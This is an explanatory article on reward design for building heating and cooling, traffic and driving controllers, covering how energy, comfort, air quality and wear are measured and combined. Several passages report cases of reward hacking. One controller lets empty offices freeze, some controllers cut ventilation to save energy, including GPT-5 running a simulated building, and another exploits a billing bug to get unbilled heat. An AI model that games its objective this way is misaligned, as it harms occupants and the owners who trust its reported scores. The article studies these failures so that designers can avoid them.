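# Reward design for real-world control with several goals: energy, comfort, safety and regulation in one signal

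## Why real plants are controlled for several goals at once

Reward design means writing a formula for what an automatic controller should achieve. The formula gives the controller a number at every time step, and the controller chooses actions to maximize the total over a day, a season or a journey. Researchers have built such controllers for heating and cooling systems, road vehicles, traffic signals, reservoirs and medical treatment. In all of these fields, several parties want conflicting things from the same system, so one formula has to cover running costs, comfort, safety and legal limits. Buildings make a good running example because the goals are familiar and public simulators let anyone repeat the experiments.

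### One building and the people who depend on it

An office building might have a heat pump, which moves heat from the outside air to the heating water, and a chiller for the summer. Fans push fresh and recirculated air through the rooms. Every few minutes, a controller sets water temperatures, valve positions and fan speeds. *Ten questions concerning reinforcement learning for building energy management* (Nagy, Henze and colleagues, 2023) reports that heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) accounts for more than 40 percent of an average building's energy use, so the owner's first concern is the energy bill.

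Reducing a building's energy bill is a different goal from reducing its energy use. *Smart building HVAC control challenge* (2026) describes a competition on simulated buildings. During the periods of highest heat demand, the winning controllers cut energy use by only 0 to 15 percent but cut the price paid for that energy by 34 to 62 percent, mostly by keeping consumption out of the expensive morning hours.

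Occupants want a comfortable temperature and fresh air. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of two Norwegian buildings in which poor air quality scored 9 out of 10 as an influence on comfort and uncomfortable temperature scored 8. Occupants also prefer different temperatures. Nagy and colleagues point out that if a controller follows the majority or the average preference, people with unusual preferences never get the temperature they want.

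Maintenance staff care about how often a heat pump's compressor switches on, because each start wears the compressor and it is the heat pump's most expensive part. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026), in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, estimate the cost at 1.3 cents per start by dividing a replacement cost of about €2,000 by a rated life of about 150,000 starts. There is a similar concern with fans, and *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) penalises changes of fan mode alongside discomfort and power use.

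The grid operator cares about when the building draws power. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for groups of buildings, therefore reports peak demand and the load factor, which compares average consumption with the peak. Regulators want limits met regardless of the savings. Indoor carbon dioxide is a typical example. In one controller that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues review, a fixed rule overrides any action that would push the concentration above 1,000 parts per million.

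### What one goal does on its own

Energy use is lowest when everything is switched off. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tuned controllers for a simulated heat pump in a 192 m² house in Brussels. When their formula gave comfort too little weight, leaving the heat pump off scored best. Over a 14-day test, the house then accumulated 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort band for one hour), an average of about seven degrees outside the band.

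Rewarding only comfort causes the opposite problem, because the plant then runs as hard as it must to correct the last fraction of a degree. When Liebeskind and colleagues raised the weight on comfort fifty-fold, one of their controllers cut discomfort from 13.1 to 3.8 kelvin-hours but used 47 percent more energy.

A penalty on compressor starts, meant to limit wear, falls to zero if the compressor never starts or never stops. Ahmed and colleagues trained two controllers on the same sum of discomfort, electricity cost and wear, and the first learned to keep the compressor running all the time. Compared with the existing controller, it cost 11.5 percent more to run in the coldest period and 53 percent more in a typical heating period, though it kept the house more comfortable in both. They argue that the reduced wear more than makes up for the extra electricity, saving 20 cents against an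 added cost of 10 cents over the cold fortnight. This comparison seems to mix units. Their costs come from BOPTEST, the public set of simulated buildings that Liebeskind and colleagues also used, and IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation* defines BOPTEST's cost figure per square metre of floor. For the whole house, the extra electricity comes to about €20.

Their second controller would be the best choice if only the bill mattered, since its bill was 31 percent lower than the existing controller's in the cold period. But it left 6.9 kelvin-hours of discomfort, compared with 0.8 for the first controller, and started the compressor 4.3 times a day, compared with 1.1 for the existing controller.

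Driving also involves several goals at once. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear and the passengers' experience, as well as effects on pedestrians, cyclists, other drivers and the climate. If the reward counted only collisions, a car could do well by staying parked. A traffic authority that counts only throughput can leave a side street on red for as long as the main road is busy.

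### The vocabulary of a learning controller

Most of the controllers above learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trained controller that heated an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April 2026.

The *state* is the condition of the plant and its surroundings at a given moment. The controller observes only part of it, such as room temperatures, weather and the time of day; the temperature deep in a wall or floor usually has no sensor. The *action* is what the controller sets. In the Madrid house, it set the temperature of the heating water and the position of each room's valve every 30 minutes, an interval chosen partly to avoid switching the compressor rapidly. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the controller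 observes into an action, here a neural network. The *reward* is the number returned after each step. In this house, it fell as power use rose and as temperatures moved further outside the comfort band. Engineers call this arrangement a Markov decision process. It assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future, which is only roughly true in a building.

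Training aims at the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a run:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ahmed and colleagues used 15-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.99, so a degree of discomfort 24 hours away counts for 38 percent of the same discomfort now, and a degree a week away counts for about a tenth of a percent. In a building that takes many hours to warm up, the discount factor affects whether heating early looks worthwhile.

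Reinforcement learning takes so many trials that it nearly always happens in a simulator. Nagy and colleagues estimate that it needs years of data in buildings, while its main alternative, *model predictive control* (MPC), needs days or weeks. MPC uses a model of the building that engineers fit to measurements. At each step, the software searches for the best plan over a coming period, often a day, carries out only the plan's first action, then measures the building again and makes a new plan.

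"Best" here means lowest on a *cost function*, which is a reward function with the sign reversed, so MPC raises the same design problem. In the clearest test of this, Liebeskind and colleagues gave the same formula to an MPC controller and two learning algorithms. At the highest weight in their main series of tests, the three differed by at most 2 percent in energy use. Changing comfort from a penalty to a strict requirement changed energy use by 7 to 33 percent. The choice of formula therefore mattered more than the choice of method in this study, but it covered only one simulated house with perfect forecasts, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

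The two methods differ in how they handle limits. MPC can include a limit directly in its planning problem, though model errors may still lead to violations. A basic learning controller accounts for a limit only through penalties in the reward, so staying within it depends more on how the designer wrote the reward.

### Why the goals end up in one number

A learning algorithm repeatedly estimates how good its current policy is and replaces it with a better one. MPC compares candidate plans. Both require a way to determine which of any two possible outcomes is better.

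Separate measurements are often not enough to determine which result the software should prefer. In the Brussels house, one MPC controller used 2.16 kWh per square metre over the fortnight and left 6.5 kelvin-hours of discomfort, while another used more energy (2.30 kWh per square metre) but left less discomfort (4.3 kelvin-hours). Giving each result a single score lets the software rank them consistently, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. The score is usually a weighted sum, which multiplies the measurement for each goal by a factor and adds the products.

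A controller can delay choosing between the goals. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a scheme for room control that first computes a set of efficient compromises and then picks one by a social-welfare rule. But a building can carry out only one action at a time, so the rule must still rank the compromises, as a reward formula would otherwise have done. Knox and colleagues conclude that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

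### The trade-off frontier

A result is on the *trade-off frontier*, or Pareto frontier, if no achievable result improves on it in one goal without doing worse in another. In practice, researchers can compare only the controllers they have tried, and *ThermoLLM* (2026) defines the frontier between energy use and comfort violations on that basis. A better controller may later move the frontier.

The fortnight averages that Liebeskind and colleagues report give a small sketch:

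| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heat pump left off | 0 | 2,390 |
| Learning controller, comfort weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| MPC, comfort weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| MPC, comfort as a strict requirement | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| Learning controller, comfort weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| Existing controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |

Of these six controllers, only the existing one lies off the frontier. Three of the others use less energy and keep the house more comfortable, so replacing it with one of them requires no trade-off between the two goals. Half of the discomfort under the existing controller occurred within two hours of a change in the comfort schedule, because it had no forecast of the schedule and did not heat in advance.

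Along the frontier, each improvement in comfort takes more energy, and the energy needed per kelvin-hour rises steeply. Going from the second row to the third, an extra 0.05 kWh per square metre removes 6.6 kelvin-hours of discomfort. Going from the fourth to the fifth, an extra 0.80 kWh removes only half a kelvin-hour. Few owners would consider that last step worthwhile, though it might be justified in a hospital ward. The measurements show how much energy each step takes, but the people responsible for the building have to decide whether the added comfort is worth it.

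### What people want and what the formula rewards

The *true objective* is what the people responsible for a plant want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy reward* is the formula that the controller optimises instead. The two can agree closely in ordinary conditions but differ in conditions nobody thought to check.

The Smart Buildings Challenge, an official competition of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026), uses a carefully built proxy as its score. Entrants control simulated offices they have never seen, and the score gives a weight of 0.6 to comfort and 0.2 each to energy cost and carbon emissions. Comfort counts only while people are in the building, which seems reasonable because nobody is there to feel cold at night. The office simulator in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) also treats comfort as perfect in an empty building.

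Shieh and Fu (2026), in *Online Identification Can Replace a Floor-Plan Prior on Unseen Buildings*, checked how their own competition entry controlled buildings when they were empty. In the coldest test scenario, the temperature in one zone fell to −30.3 °C, and 27 percent of all zone readings were below 5 °C. In a real office the pipes would have burst, but the simulator does not model freezing and the score does not count it. The two conventional rule-based controllers used for comparison kept empty zones above a minimum temperature, normally 12 °C, but the score did not reward this. Adding a 5 °C frost target to Shieh and Fu's controller worsened its score by 0.7 to 5.1 percent, depending on the set of buildings.

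The score also leaves out air quality. Shieh and Fu tested four versions of their controller on an office floor in BOPTEST, which measures carbon dioxide separately. All four beat the building's own controller on thermal discomfort, energy, cost and emissions in every scenario. But in the two heating scenarios, all four had carbon dioxide violations of 272 to 4,767 ppm-hours per zone, while the building's own controller had none.

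In these cases the formula simply left out something people cared about. When optimisation raises the proxy reward while the true objective falls, this is usually called reward hacking.

The designer first has to decide which sensor reading stands for comfort or for wear. A formula then combines the readings using weights, though some requirements work better as limits outside the sum. A controller can optimise even a careful formula in ways nobody wanted, so the designer also needs to know how such failures arise and what they have looked like in cooling plants and road vehicles. That knowledge guides two rounds of checks, first of the formula before training and then of the trained controller before it takes over the plant.

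## Turning each goal into a measured quantity

A reward term needs a number that sensors or meters can supply at every time step. Most goals can be measured in several ways, and two reasonable measures can rank the same controllers in opposite order. Designers also have to combine readings from many rooms and hours, and a careless average can hide a fault that one sensor recorded clearly.

### Energy, cost and carbon

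Energy is the easiest goal to measure because meters already record it. For BOPTEST, IBPSA specifies the sum

E = (1/A) Σ PₜΔt

where P is the power of all heating, cooling, fan and pump equipment in kilowatts, Δt is the length of a step in hours and A is the floor area. The unit is kilowatt-hours per square metre. Multiplying each step's energy by the price at that moment gives cost, and multiplying it by an emission factor (kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour) gives carbon.

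Energy use, cost and emissions can move in opposite directions when prices or emission factors change during the day. Suppose electricity costs 10 cents per kWh at night and 30 cents in the daytime. A controller that uses 12 kWh at night instead of 10 kWh in the daytime raises energy use by 20 percent but cuts the cost from €3.00 to €1.20.

None of these sums includes the building's highest power draw, so IBPSA measures it separately, as the largest 15-minute average. This peak is awkward to put in a reward because it depends on the whole run. A single step's reward can reflect it only if the software tracks the highest value so far.

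*The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) describes sbsim, an open-source office simulator that uses a ratio instead. It divides the energy cost of each step by what that step would cost with all equipment at full capacity, and treats carbon the same way. Its "3C" reward is a weighted sum of comfort, cost and carbon terms, each between −1 and 0. A total of 0 would mean perfect comfort with no energy use. The ratio has no unit, so it is easy to add to other terms. But it depends on equipment size, so a building with an oversized boiler gets a smaller penalty for burning the same amount of gas.

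The point at which energy use is measured also matters. In the simulator for the Smart Buildings Challenge, the gas bill depends on the hot-water temperature the controller requests, but the heating coils use the actual temperature in the tank. Shieh and Fu explain that a controller can therefore get unbilled heat by requesting cooler water than the tank holds. Their own controller always requests the maximum temperature. When they corrected the billing, the competition's simple reference controller scored 5.6 percent worse, so it had been benefiting from the error even though it does no optimisation.

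### Comfort

The usual measure of discomfort at one step is the distance outside a comfort band with lower limit L and upper limit U:

c = max(0, L − T) + max(0, T − U)

Adding c over all steps and multiplying by the step length in hours gives kelvin-hours. For example, two hours at 18.5 °C with a lower limit of 20 °C come to 3 kelvin-hours.

Degree-hours treat one degree of deviation for ten hours as equal to ten degrees for one hour, which few occupants would accept. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that must work in many buildings, squares the distance from a target temperature, so the hour at ten degrees counts ten times as much as the ten hours at one degree. But its formula has no comfort band, so it penalises even deviations nobody would notice. *CityLearn v2* reports the share of time steps outside a band, so a tenth of a degree outside it counts the same as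 ten degrees. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) criticises counts of uncomfortable hours for this reason, and adds that degree-hours are hard to compare between buildings because they are a running total.

In sbsim, the penalty rises smoothly and then levels off. For an occupied room below its heating setpoint H, the comfort term is

C = −1 / (1 + exp(λ(T − H + Δ)))

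where Δ is the distance at which the loss reaches one half and λ sets the steepness. Goldfeder and colleagues chose this shape because people tolerate small deviations, and because a room eventually becomes so uncomfortable that further cooling makes no difference to its occupants. With λ = 2 and Δ = 3, for example, a room one degree too cold loses 0.02, a room three degrees too cold loses 0.5 and a room six degrees too cold loses 0.998. There is almost nothing left to lose after that. If the controller cannot bring a very cold room most of the way back, the reward gives it little reason to try.

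Air temperature also leaves out much of what people feel. The standards ISO 7730 and ASHRAE 55 use the *predicted mean vote* (PMV), which estimates how a group of people would rate their thermal sensation from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). Its six inputs are air temperature, the temperature of surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, physical activity and clothing. A second formula converts the vote to the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people (PPD):

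PPD = 100 − 95 exp(−0.03353 PMV⁴ − 0.2179 PMV²)

The predicted percentage of people dissatisfied is 5 percent even when the predicted mean vote is 0, or neutral, and 10 percent when it is +0.5 or −0.5.

Few buildings measure all six inputs. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) used a temperature band instead of PMV because their Moroccan test site lacks the necessary sensors. *Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024), a field study of home air conditioning, calculated an average PPD of 7.2 percent with the new controller and 8.5 percent without it, but assumed constant air speed, activity and clothing. The occupants could report discomfort on a web form and did so only once. According to the study, PPD may also be inaccurate when conditions change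 quickly. This is a concern for any controller that saves money by moving heating or cooling to other hours.

Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, put PMV directly into the reward, with a comfort term of 1 − |PMV|/3. They trained controllers for five simulated homes with batteries, holding air speed and activity constant and varying clothing by season. Their version of the CityLearn simulator did not provide indoor temperature, so they used outdoor temperature instead, which a controller cannot change. If the remaining inputs were also weather readings or fixed values, as seems to be the case, the controller's actions had no effect on the comfort term.

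Their results do not show a benefit from PMV either. With identical weights, the PMV reward led to costs 15 percent above the rule-based controller's, compared with 11 percent for an ordinary temperature penalty. It also did worse on average on all five reported measures, though none of them measured comfort. Zaregarizi and Yavari emphasise a large improvement over a simpler temperature reward, which led to costs 40 percent above the rule-based controller's. But the simpler reward also gave half as much weight to the term for price and carbon, so the improvement may have nothing to do with PMV.

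### Air quality

BOPTEST measures air quality as the amount by which carbon dioxide exceeds a threshold, multiplied by time. With a threshold of 1,000 parts per million, three hours at 1,200 come to 600 ppm-hours. Carbon dioxide mainly shows how much fresh air reaches the people in a room, and it is a poor measure of smoke from outside or fumes from new furniture.

Many rewards, including the 3C reward, have no air-quality term. Since heating, cooling or drying outdoor air takes energy, a reward for energy and temperature alone usually favours as little ventilation as the equipment allows. A comparison on energy alone can also pick the wrong controller. In *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Shioda, Terashima and Nagai, 2026), the language model GPT-5 ran a simulated four-zone building for five summer days. GPT-5 used 6.8 to 7.4 percent less electricity than a controller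 following standard industry rules, but brought in less outdoor air and met the carbon dioxide limit less often. A reinforcement-learning controller saved 4.5 percent but improved both temperature and carbon dioxide compliance. Some of GPT-5's extra saving probably came from ventilating less.

Designers can also measure the airflow itself. ASHRAE Standard 62.1 sets a minimum for outdoor air:

V = RₚN + RₐA

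where N is the number of people and A the floor area. Goldfeder and colleagues give office values of 5 cubic feet per minute per person and 0.06 per square foot. Twenty people in 2,000 square feet therefore need 220 cubic feet per minute. Raising the rate to 30 per person, which another ASHRAE standard specifies for controlling infection, brings the total to 720. *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026) leaves air quality out of its reward, which contains only temperature, and overrides the controller whenever it requests less than a calculated minimum of fresh air. A minimum for the whole building may still fail its most crowded room. Shioda and colleagues point out that one central ventilation command can give some zones too much air while the busiest one approaches its limit.

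### Wear

Wear rarely has a sensor, so designers charge for an event that causes it. Ahmed and colleagues charge for compressor starts:

wear cost = €0.0133 × max(0, dₜ − dₜ₋₁)

where d is 1 while the compressor runs and 0 while it is off. A start less than an hour after the previous one costs extra. Their reward adds this to electricity in euros and discomfort in kelvin-hours, all with a weight of 1. One kelvin-hour is therefore worth one euro, or 75 compressor starts.

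The controller that kept the compressor running used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that earns a bonus for varied actions. It learned to modulate, varying the compressor's power without switching it off. The cheaper controller used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes at each update. It learned to cycle, leaving the compressor off for 61 percent of the steps in the cold scenario and 82 percent in the typical one, and often running it at full power in between.

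Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithms, since the reward was the same. They did not train either algorithm without the wear term, which charges for compressor starts, so it is unclear whether that term had any effect. The charge was small. In the cold fortnight, the existing controller's electricity cost about €12 a day for the whole house, and its compressor starts cost 1.4 cents.

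The SAC controller's record of zero starts also depends on counting the compressor as on whenever the command exceeded 0.1 percent of capacity. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a real variable-speed compressor needs 10 to 20 percent to run stably. The average command in the typical scenario was 9.8 percent, so a real machine would have had to switch off some of the time.

The existing controller does better when judged by movement instead of starts. In the cold scenario, its command changed by an average of 2.1 percent of capacity per step, compared with 4.6 percent for the SAC controller. Movement is a suitable measure for valves and dampers, which wear as they move. Neither measure counts running hours, which are highest for a compressor that never stops.

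### Throughput

For traffic, average speed and average travel time can rank the same plans differently, even though they sound like the same goal. Suppose ten cars each have to cover one kilometre. In one plan, nine drive at 90 km/h and the tenth crawls at 5 km/h behind a closed gate. The average speed is 81.5 km/h, but the tenth car takes 12 minutes, which raises the average travel time to 108 seconds. In another plan, all ten drive at 60 km/h and take 60 seconds each. The first plan is better by average speed but worse by average travel time.

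The discrepancy arises because travel time is distance divided by speed, so it grows without limit as a car approaches a standstill, while a stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share. Dividing total distance by total time avoids the discrepancy and gives 33 km/h for the plan with the stuck car. This measure still leaves out cars that have not yet entered the measured road. A later section describes how a learning controller behaved in a traffic experiment when speed replaced travel time.

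### Safety margin

The simplest safety measure counts the time steps spent beyond a limit. With a carbon dioxide limit of 1,000 ppm, this count doesn't distinguish 990 ppm from 600, or 1,010 from 3,000. The margin, defined as the limit minus the reading, is different for all four. But if the reward keeps rising with the margin, the controller has an incentive to keep ventilating a room that is already safe, and lowering the level from 700 to 500 ppm uses energy. A designer can cap the reward at a chosen margin.

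Ziadi and colleagues report several measures for a simulated year in eight zones, with a permitted band of 20 to 26 °C. At least one zone was outside the band in 46.6 percent of time steps under a rule-based controller, 37.8 percent under SAC and 15.4 percent under PPO. SAC's share was about two and a half times PPO's. The gap was larger in the median zone's degree-hours, which were 4,513 under SAC and 615 under PPO, a ratio of more than seven.

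They also report a "safety margin" of 2.003 °C. This is half the width of the band (3 °C) minus 0.997 °C, their estimate of how far temperatures could stray from the recorded ones. It doesn't measure how far temperatures stayed from the limits. Their proof of safety requires every recorded temperature to stay at least 0.997 °C inside the band, roughly between 21 and 25 °C, but the check they describe confirms only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C. The 2.003 °C figure is also for a PPO controller that they retrained with 99 percent of the weight on comfort, not the one with violations in 15.4 percent of steps.

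### Combining rooms

A building has ten rooms and a comfort band of 20 to 24 °C. Nine rooms are at 20.56 °C and one is at 15 °C. The average is 20 °C, so a penalty on the average is zero even though one room is too cold. The table compares this building with one where all ten rooms are at 19.5 °C.

| Way of combining the rooms | One room at 15 °C | All rooms at 19.5 °C |
|---|---:|---:|
| Penalty on the average temperature | 0 K | 0.5 K |
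| Average of the rooms' penalties | 0.5 K | 0.5 K |
| Average of the squared penalties | 2.5 K² | 0.25 K² |
| Penalty of the worst room | 5 K | 0.5 K |
| Share of rooms outside the band | 10% | 100% |

Averaging the penalties gives the buildings the same score. Squaring them or taking the worst room gives the building with the cold room a worse score, and the other two rules give it a better one. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning Applications* lists comfort in every zone, instead of on average, as a requirement for real buildings.

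Both BOPTEST and sbsim average the penalties across zones, which dilutes a serious fault in one zone of a large building. The sbsim office in *Quantifying the Energy Floor* has 126 zones and a comfort weight of 0.2. The maximum comfort penalty in one occupied zone lowers the reward by 0.2/126, or about 0.0016. Cost and carbon have a combined weight of 0.8, so cutting both by 0.2 percent of their maximum offsets that loss. Empty zones count in the average too, so the discomfort of a person working alone late at night has the same small effect on the reward.

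Weighting every zone equally gives each person in a crowded zone less weight. The worst zone under Ziadi and colleagues' SAC controller had 10,713 degree-hours of violation, more than twice the median. It houses 8 of the 35 occupants in 16 square metres but supplies only one of the eight comfort penalties in the reward.

Software packages also differ in how they count uncomfortable hours. DesignBuilder, a building-simulation program, comes with a warning that its comfort objective differs from the summary in EnergyPlus, a widely used simulation engine. EnergyPlus counts every hour in which any zone is uncomfortable. If ten rooms are each too cold for one hour, at ten different times, EnergyPlus counts ten hours, while the average per room is one hour.

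### Combining hours

Averages over time can hide faults in the same way. A room that spends twelve hours at 17 °C and twelve at 25 °C has a daily average of 21 °C, well inside the band. Calculating the penalty at each time step and then adding the results gives 48 kelvin-hours. Even then, averaging the penalty over a long run makes short episodes look harmless. The existing controller in Liebeskind and colleagues' Brussels house averaged only 0.18 degrees outside the band over a fortnight, but half of its discomfort occurred just after changes in the comfort schedule.

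Discounting also weights some hours more than others, and errors in it can go unnoticed. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* found that sbsim multiplied future rewards by 0.9 per five-minute step, on top of the learning algorithm's own factor of 0.99, for a combined factor of 0.891. Discomfort two hours ahead therefore counted for 6 percent of the same discomfort now, instead of the intended 79 percent. When the study removed the extra discount and doubled the comfort weight to 0.4, the controller began heating in advance and the daily cost rose by 3.6 percent.

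### Hours when nobody is there

An *occupancy mask* multiplies discomfort by 1 when people are present and by 0 when they are not. Goldfeder and colleagues use one because they regard comfort as undefined in an empty zone. But in their printed formula for cold rooms, the mask multiplies only part of the expression, so an empty room below its heating setpoint scores −1, the worst possible value. A controller trained with that formula would learn to heat empty rooms. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* describes the comfort loss as zero in unoccupied periods, so the mistake seems to be only in the printed formula.

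When the mask works as intended, the comfort term is zero in empty hours, so changing its weight has no effect during those hours. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* tested SAC controllers on a two-storey California office on a July day, with outdoor temperatures of 15 to 20 °C. The building's fixed schedule cost $41.27 a day, and the standard SAC controller cost $37.18. Changing the reward weights, the planning horizon or the controller's inputs left the cost between $37.18 and $37.42. Holding both controls at their lowest settings all day cost $35.51.

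Most of the remaining gap came from the training data. The standard controller had started from examples of the building's wasteful schedule, and an otherwise similar controller without them reached $35.57. None of these controllers, including the one at the lowest settings, had any comfort violations. The weather was so mild that comfort hardly constrained the controllers even when people were in the building, so we can't tell from this experiment what the mask does in winter. Shieh and Fu's frozen office, where one zone fell to −30.3 °C, is much better evidence of that.

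The times at which the occupancy mask switches on and off also affect the controller's behavior. Shieh and Fu's controller switches off the air handlers and the pump around the end of the working day, because the score already counts the building as empty at that step. The mask also depends on accurate data about who is present. Goldfeder and colleagues had no occupancy measurements for their initial dataset, so they simulated random arrivals and departures on workdays. They assumed that nobody comes in at weekends, so someone who works on a Saturday has no effect on the reward.

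A wider temperature band for empty hours still penalizes extreme temperatures. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) allows 21 to 24 °C when people are home and 15 to 30 °C when they are out. The controller can still save energy by letting the empty house cool, but ten hours at 5 °C would add 100 kelvin-hours to the discomfort total, whereas a mask would exclude those hours from the total.

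## Adding the goals together: what a weighted sum can and cannot say

Once every goal has a measurement, designers usually combine the measurements in a weighted sum. With energy cost E in euros, discomfort D in kelvin-hours and compressor starts S, the return over a run is

−(aE + bD + cS)

where a, b and c are the weights. The ratio of any two weights is an exchange rate. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.02, spending up to 50 cents to prevent one kelvin-hour raises the return, and spending more lowers it. The same weights imply a rate that nobody may have thought about: one kelvin-hour is worth 25 compressor starts.

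Only the ratios between the weights determine which policy is best, because multiplying every weight by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Scaling the weights can still change training, because SAC's bonus for varied actions has less influence when the other terms are ten times larger.

The exchange rates in a weighted sum are also constant. The hundredth kelvin-hour adds the same penalty as the first, whether it falls on a mild day or during a freezing week. This makes the formula easy to read but causes odd behaviour.

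### Linear and quadratic penalties in one room

Consider a single room in steady winter weather. In the simplest room model that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe, heat leaks out in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. Suppose the room loses 0.5 kW for every kelvin of difference, a heat pump delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity, and electricity costs €0.24 per kWh. Keeping the room one kelvin cooler then saves

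0.5 kW ÷ 3 × €0.24 per kWh = €0.04 per hour

If it is 0 °C outside and the comfort band starts at 20 °C, holding the room at 20 °C costs 80 cents an hour. Now add a linear penalty of w euros per kelvin-hour. When the room settles d kelvin below the band, the total hourly cost is

0.80 − 0.04d + wd

Each additional kelvin below 20 °C changes the total by w − 0.04. With w = 0.03, the penalty for an unheated room is 60 cents an hour, which is less than the 80 cents it costs to heat it, so the best policy is to stop heating. With w = 0.05, the penalty rises to €1.00, so the best policy is to hold the room at exactly 20 °C. No weight makes 19 °C the single best temperature. If a designer starts at 0.01 and raises the weight in small steps, the best policy stays the same until the weight passes 0.04, then switches from no heating to holding 20 °C.

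A quadratic penalty behaves differently. The hourly cost becomes

0.80 − 0.04d + wd²

and it is lowest where one more kelvin of cold would save as much as it adds in penalty. That happens when 0.04 = 2wd, so the room settles d = 0.02/w kelvin too cold. A weight of 0.01 leaves it 2 K below the band, a weight of 0.1 leaves it 0.2 K below, and a weight of 1 leaves it 0.02 K below. The shortfall never reaches zero at any finite weight. Close to the edge of the band, the squared penalty is almost flat, while the saving is still 4 cents per kelvin.

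The choice matters most when conditions change after the designer sets the weights. If the tariff doubles to €0.48 per kWh, each kelvin saves 8 cents an hour. The table shows the temperature the room settles at before and after the change.

| Penalty | Tariff €0.24 | Tariff €0.48 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear, 0.06 | 20 °C | heating off |
| Quadratic, 0.02 | 19 °C | 18 °C |
| Linear 0.06 plus quadratic 0.01 | 20 °C | 19 °C |

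With the linear penalty, the price change takes the controller from perfect comfort to no heating, even though the reward is unchanged. With the quadratic penalty, the temperature drops by only one degree. Using both terms keeps the temperature at exactly 20 °C at the old price and limits the loss of comfort at the new one.

The threshold for a linear penalty also depends on the heat pump's efficiency and the room's heat loss. Heat pumps work less efficiently in very cold weather. If this one delivered 1.8 units of heat per unit of electricity, lowering the room temperature by one kelvin would save 6.7 cents an hour, so a weight of 0.06 would switch the heating off in the coldest weather of the year. A leakier room that loses 1 kW per kelvin has a threshold of 8 cents even at the original price and efficiency, so the same weight can give full comfort in one building and no heating in another.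 Real rooms take hours to cool, so the switch is less abrupt than in this steady-state example, but the threshold still exists.

### A compromise that no weights select

A weighted sum can also miss a good solution entirely. Suppose a building has three possible policies, with these daily costs in energy and discomfort:

- A costs (10, 0), so it is warm and expensive.
- B costs (6, 6).
- C costs (0, 10), so it uses no energy and the building freezes.

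B is on the trade-off frontier because neither A nor C beats it on both goals, and many owners would choose it. But no weighted sum of the two goals would select it. If energy has a weight of w and discomfort a weight of 1 − w, A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w) and B always scores 6. B would have the best (lowest) score only if 10w and 10(1 − w) were both above 6, which is impossible because they add up to 10.

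*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) explains that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave part of the frontier, which is where B lies. On a graph, the straight line from A to C passes through (5, 5), and B is on the worse side of it. If B were at (4, 4) instead, any weight on energy between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. A frontier can be concave when equipment runs efficiently at full output but inefficiently at half output, because the compromise then wastes energy. A designer who tries many weights on such a plant sees the result jump from A to C and may conclude that there is nothing in between.

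A mixture of policies can fill the gap. Running A on half the days and C on the other half averages (5, 5), which beats B on both goals. But the people in the building are then much too cold every other day, while under B no day is worse than 6.

### Judging the average or judging each day

The mixture can be better or worse than B, depending on whether we average the days before or after scoring them. Suppose the score is the larger of the two costs, so lower is better. If we average the days first, the mixture's costs are (5, 5) and its score is 5, which beats B's 6. If we score each day first, the mixture scores 10 every day, because each day is either very expensive or very cold, so B is better.

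Researchers call these criteria the *scalarised expected return*, which applies the scoring rule to the average result, and the *expected scalarised return*, which averages the scores of the individual runs. If u is the scoring rule and G the vector of returns from one run, they are

u(E[G]) and E[u(G)]

With a weighted sum, scoring the average outcome gives the same result as averaging the scores of individual runs, so a designer never has to choose between the two. With other scoring rules, they can disagree completely. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy earns 50 percent more than another on both goals on average, yet scores zero on every run. This can happen when the score is the product of the amounts earned on the two goals and each run earns nothing on one of them.

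The survey advises scoring the average when a policy runs many times and its returns accumulate, and *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats this advice. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company that processes many videos each day and cares about average power use and delay. By contrast, a patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about that one outcome. A building has both kinds of goal. The owner pays for the total energy used over all the days, so the average is the right measure for energy, but the occupants experience each cold day separately.

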